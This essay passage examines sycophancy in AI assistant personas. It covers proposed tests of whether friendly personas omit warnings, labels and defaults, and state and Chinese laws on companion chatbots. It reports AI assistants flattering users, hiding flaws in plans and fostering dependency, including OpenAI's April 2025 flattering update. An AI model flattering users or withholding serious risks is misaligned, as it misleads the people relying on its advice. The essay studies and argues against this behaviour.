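A company can check whether warmth changes its assistant's advice by sending the same questions to every persona. Suppose it sends 200 plans that each have a serious flaw, and the Candid persona mentions the flaw 160 times but the Friendly persona only 120 times. People who chose Friendly for its tone would get 40 fewer warnings, which they hadn't agreed to. If both personas mentioned the flaw 160 times, the choice would affect only manner. Companies could publish these counts without revealing anything about their users.

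A minimum standard of honesty would require every persona to pass such a test. Company rules already include similar standards. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says the assistant should not flatter users or change its position just to agree with them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for tact without dishonesty and lets users request harsher feedback. But written rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI already had rules against sycophancy when it released the flattering update of April 2025.

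Training can bring models closer to their rules, as the fall in Claude's sycophancy between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 suggests. Deciding what the minimum should include is harder. A ban on false statements is fairly clear, but a duty to mention serious risks requires judgement because no answer can mention everything. The minimum also needs an exception for pretence, since a comedy writer who asks for a grovelling butler isn't misled by the butler's compliments.

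Different settings for different subjects would suit people who want a playful assistant for recipes and a plain one for questions about money. In the experiment with eight personality sliders, participants chose different chatbots for different tasks, but the researchers didn't measure whether this led to better advice. A company could also make an assistant more candid only when people ask what to do in their own lives. That would affect about 6% of conversations if its users asked for such advice as often as Claude's do. But the software would have to recognise those conversations, and it could miss some, such as when someone deciding whether to end a marriage only asks how to word a text message.

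### Helping people choose

Trying the personas first should help people who have the wrong idea of what Candid is like. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people found a human stranger much less judgemental than they had expected. But most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still chose the agreeable assistant after a trial. People can tell within a few minutes whether an assistant is pleasant, but they usually need longer to find out whether its advice was good. A company could let people use each persona for a week and ask them about the results a month later, though many would forget which one had advised them.

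Plain labels would tell users what a persona does as well as how it sounds. Friendly's label might say "less likely to point out problems with your plan", if that were true. In Maier and colleagues' analysis, nudges that provide information had an average effect of d = 0.25 before the correction for publication bias and 0.00 after it. If we apply the larger figure to the 54.6% who want agreement, using the same conversion between d and odds as before, we get

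new odds = (54.6 / 45.4) / e^(1.81 × 0.25) = 0.76

which means that about 43% would choose the agreeable persona. With the corrected figure, the share would stay at 54.6%. Even the optimistic estimate makes little difference if few people see the label. If ten users in 100 open the menu, about one of them changes their mind, compared with about 11 if everyone has to choose.

Reminders would reach people who never open the menu. An assistant could occasionally tell users which persona they have and show how another would have answered their last question. Mertens and colleagues group reminders with other nudges that help people carry out their intentions. The average effect for that group was 0.22 before the correction and 0.01 after.

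Successful reminders could also have an unwelcome effect, because they help people get what they want, which may be more agreement. Suppose reminders doubled the number of choosers in the 100-user example from 10 to 20. The number of people with the agreeable persona would fall from 95.5 to 90.9 with an agreeable default, but rise from 5.5 to 10.9 with a candid one.

A button that asks for the best case against a plan would let people keep a friendly persona and still get criticism when they need it. Some people seem to want this. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and correcting mistakes, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. But people don't always use what they ask for. Half the participants in Jonas's study of nuclear power asked ChatGPT for further sources and then barely skimmed them.

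The people who most need the button may be the least likely to press it, because they are sure they're right. An assistant could instead mention one serious objection by default whenever a plan would be hard to undo. Users could turn this off, and they would keep the persona they prefer. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also raised drawbacks without being asked, and people's choices became less extreme.

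### Who should decide

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that personality and style options are unlikely to be enough to prevent flattery, and that companies will mainly have to change the models. Most of their participants chose the agreeable assistant, and users can push any assistant towards validation during a conversation. If a company relies on a menu, the users most attracted to flattery will therefore have to choose against it themselves.

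The researchers also say that offering a choice doesn't reduce people's preference for sycophancy. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because everyone had the same three unlabelled options and there was no comparison group with labels or a different menu. They suggest testing labels, prompts to reflect and warnings about the consequences.

Other people think adults should decide for themselves what kind of conversation they want. We don't stop anyone from confiding in an indulgent friend, and a person who has just had bad news may know better than a company whether they need comfort or criticism. A company usually knows little about the user's life and has its own interests. If it decides which of a user's beliefs need challenging, it gains influence over what they believe as well as how the assistant talks to them. The harms measured so far are also modest. Over three weeks, the agreeable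 assistant made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but its effect on their emotional well-being was no different from that of the neutral or challenging assistant.

The case for letting users choose a persona is weaker when they don't know what they are choosing. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the approving assistant objective or fair, and someone who picks an assistant because it seems fair hasn't agreed to flattery. The case is also weaker when the choice harms someone else. If an assistant persuades a user that they owe their sister no apology, the sister had no say in the user's choice of persona.

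A company that wanted to protect only the most vulnerable users would have trouble identifying them, because the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found weren't concentrated among people with fewer social ties or more trust in AI.

A company has to pick a default before users choose a persona, so it can't settle on one just by respecting their choices. Respect for choice is a good reason not to force a blunt assistant on everyone, but a candid default doesn't do that, because anyone who wants a gentler persona can still select it. A harder question is whether users should be able to switch off honesty as well as bluntness. If someone sincerely asks whether their business plan will work, letting them choose a persona that hides the plan's main flaw gives them less control over their life, because they can't take the flaw into account.

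### What the law requires

Most American chatbot laws are about suicide, sexual content and people mistaking chatbots for humans. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares state laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to direct people who mention suicide or self-harm to help. Most also restrict manipulating minors, for example by offering them points or rewards to keep chatting.

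Telling people that an assistant is AI does little about flattery. ChatGPT users already know that it is AI, and Hruschka and Appel's participants knew this about their assistant too. It is also unclear how far the laws that require this disclosure apply to general assistants. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, though five states use broader definitions.

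A few laws address praise directly. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The law also requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human, every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Oregon has also restricted manipulative techniques, but California's 2025 law did not, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

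California has since gone further for children. Its legislature passed SB 1119, called Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the bill as the country's most comprehensive protection for children who use chatbots. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. An earlier version of SB 1119 required measures to prevent "overly sycophantic responses" to children, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 1119*.

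Lawmakers have found sycophancy hard to define. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), a parallel bill, as it stood in April, defined it as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Sycophancy counted as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions. This definition doesn't depend on whether the praise is deserved. Praise for a child's good essay could count as sycophantic if its main effect was to keep the child chatting, while false praise without that main purpose or effect would not.

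Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objects that "excessive praise" is subjective. The foundation, which favours free markets, also worries that companies unsure of users' ages will collect more personal data or restrict lawful services for everyone. A company that couldn't tell teenagers from adults might, for example, remove its warmest persona.

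China regulates the relationship between people and AI more directly. In 2026 it finalised interim measures for what it calls human-like interactive AI services. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, providers must address emotional dependency, discourage addictive use, protect vulnerable users and make sure that their systems don't try to replace human relationships. These rules could cover an agreeable persona that made people dependent, but probably not an assistant that wrongly praised a business plan once.

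JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, makes the proposal closest to the question of defaults. It suggests requiring a default model "with limited sycophancy". Users would need an account to choose other versions. In the 100-user example, this would be the candid default, but switching would be slightly harder.

The proposal isn't law, and rules like it could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. JCOTS notes a debate over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, and whether users have a right to receive them. If courts recognize that right, a state may find it easier to require an honest default than to ban an agreeable persona, because adults can still get any answer by asking for it.
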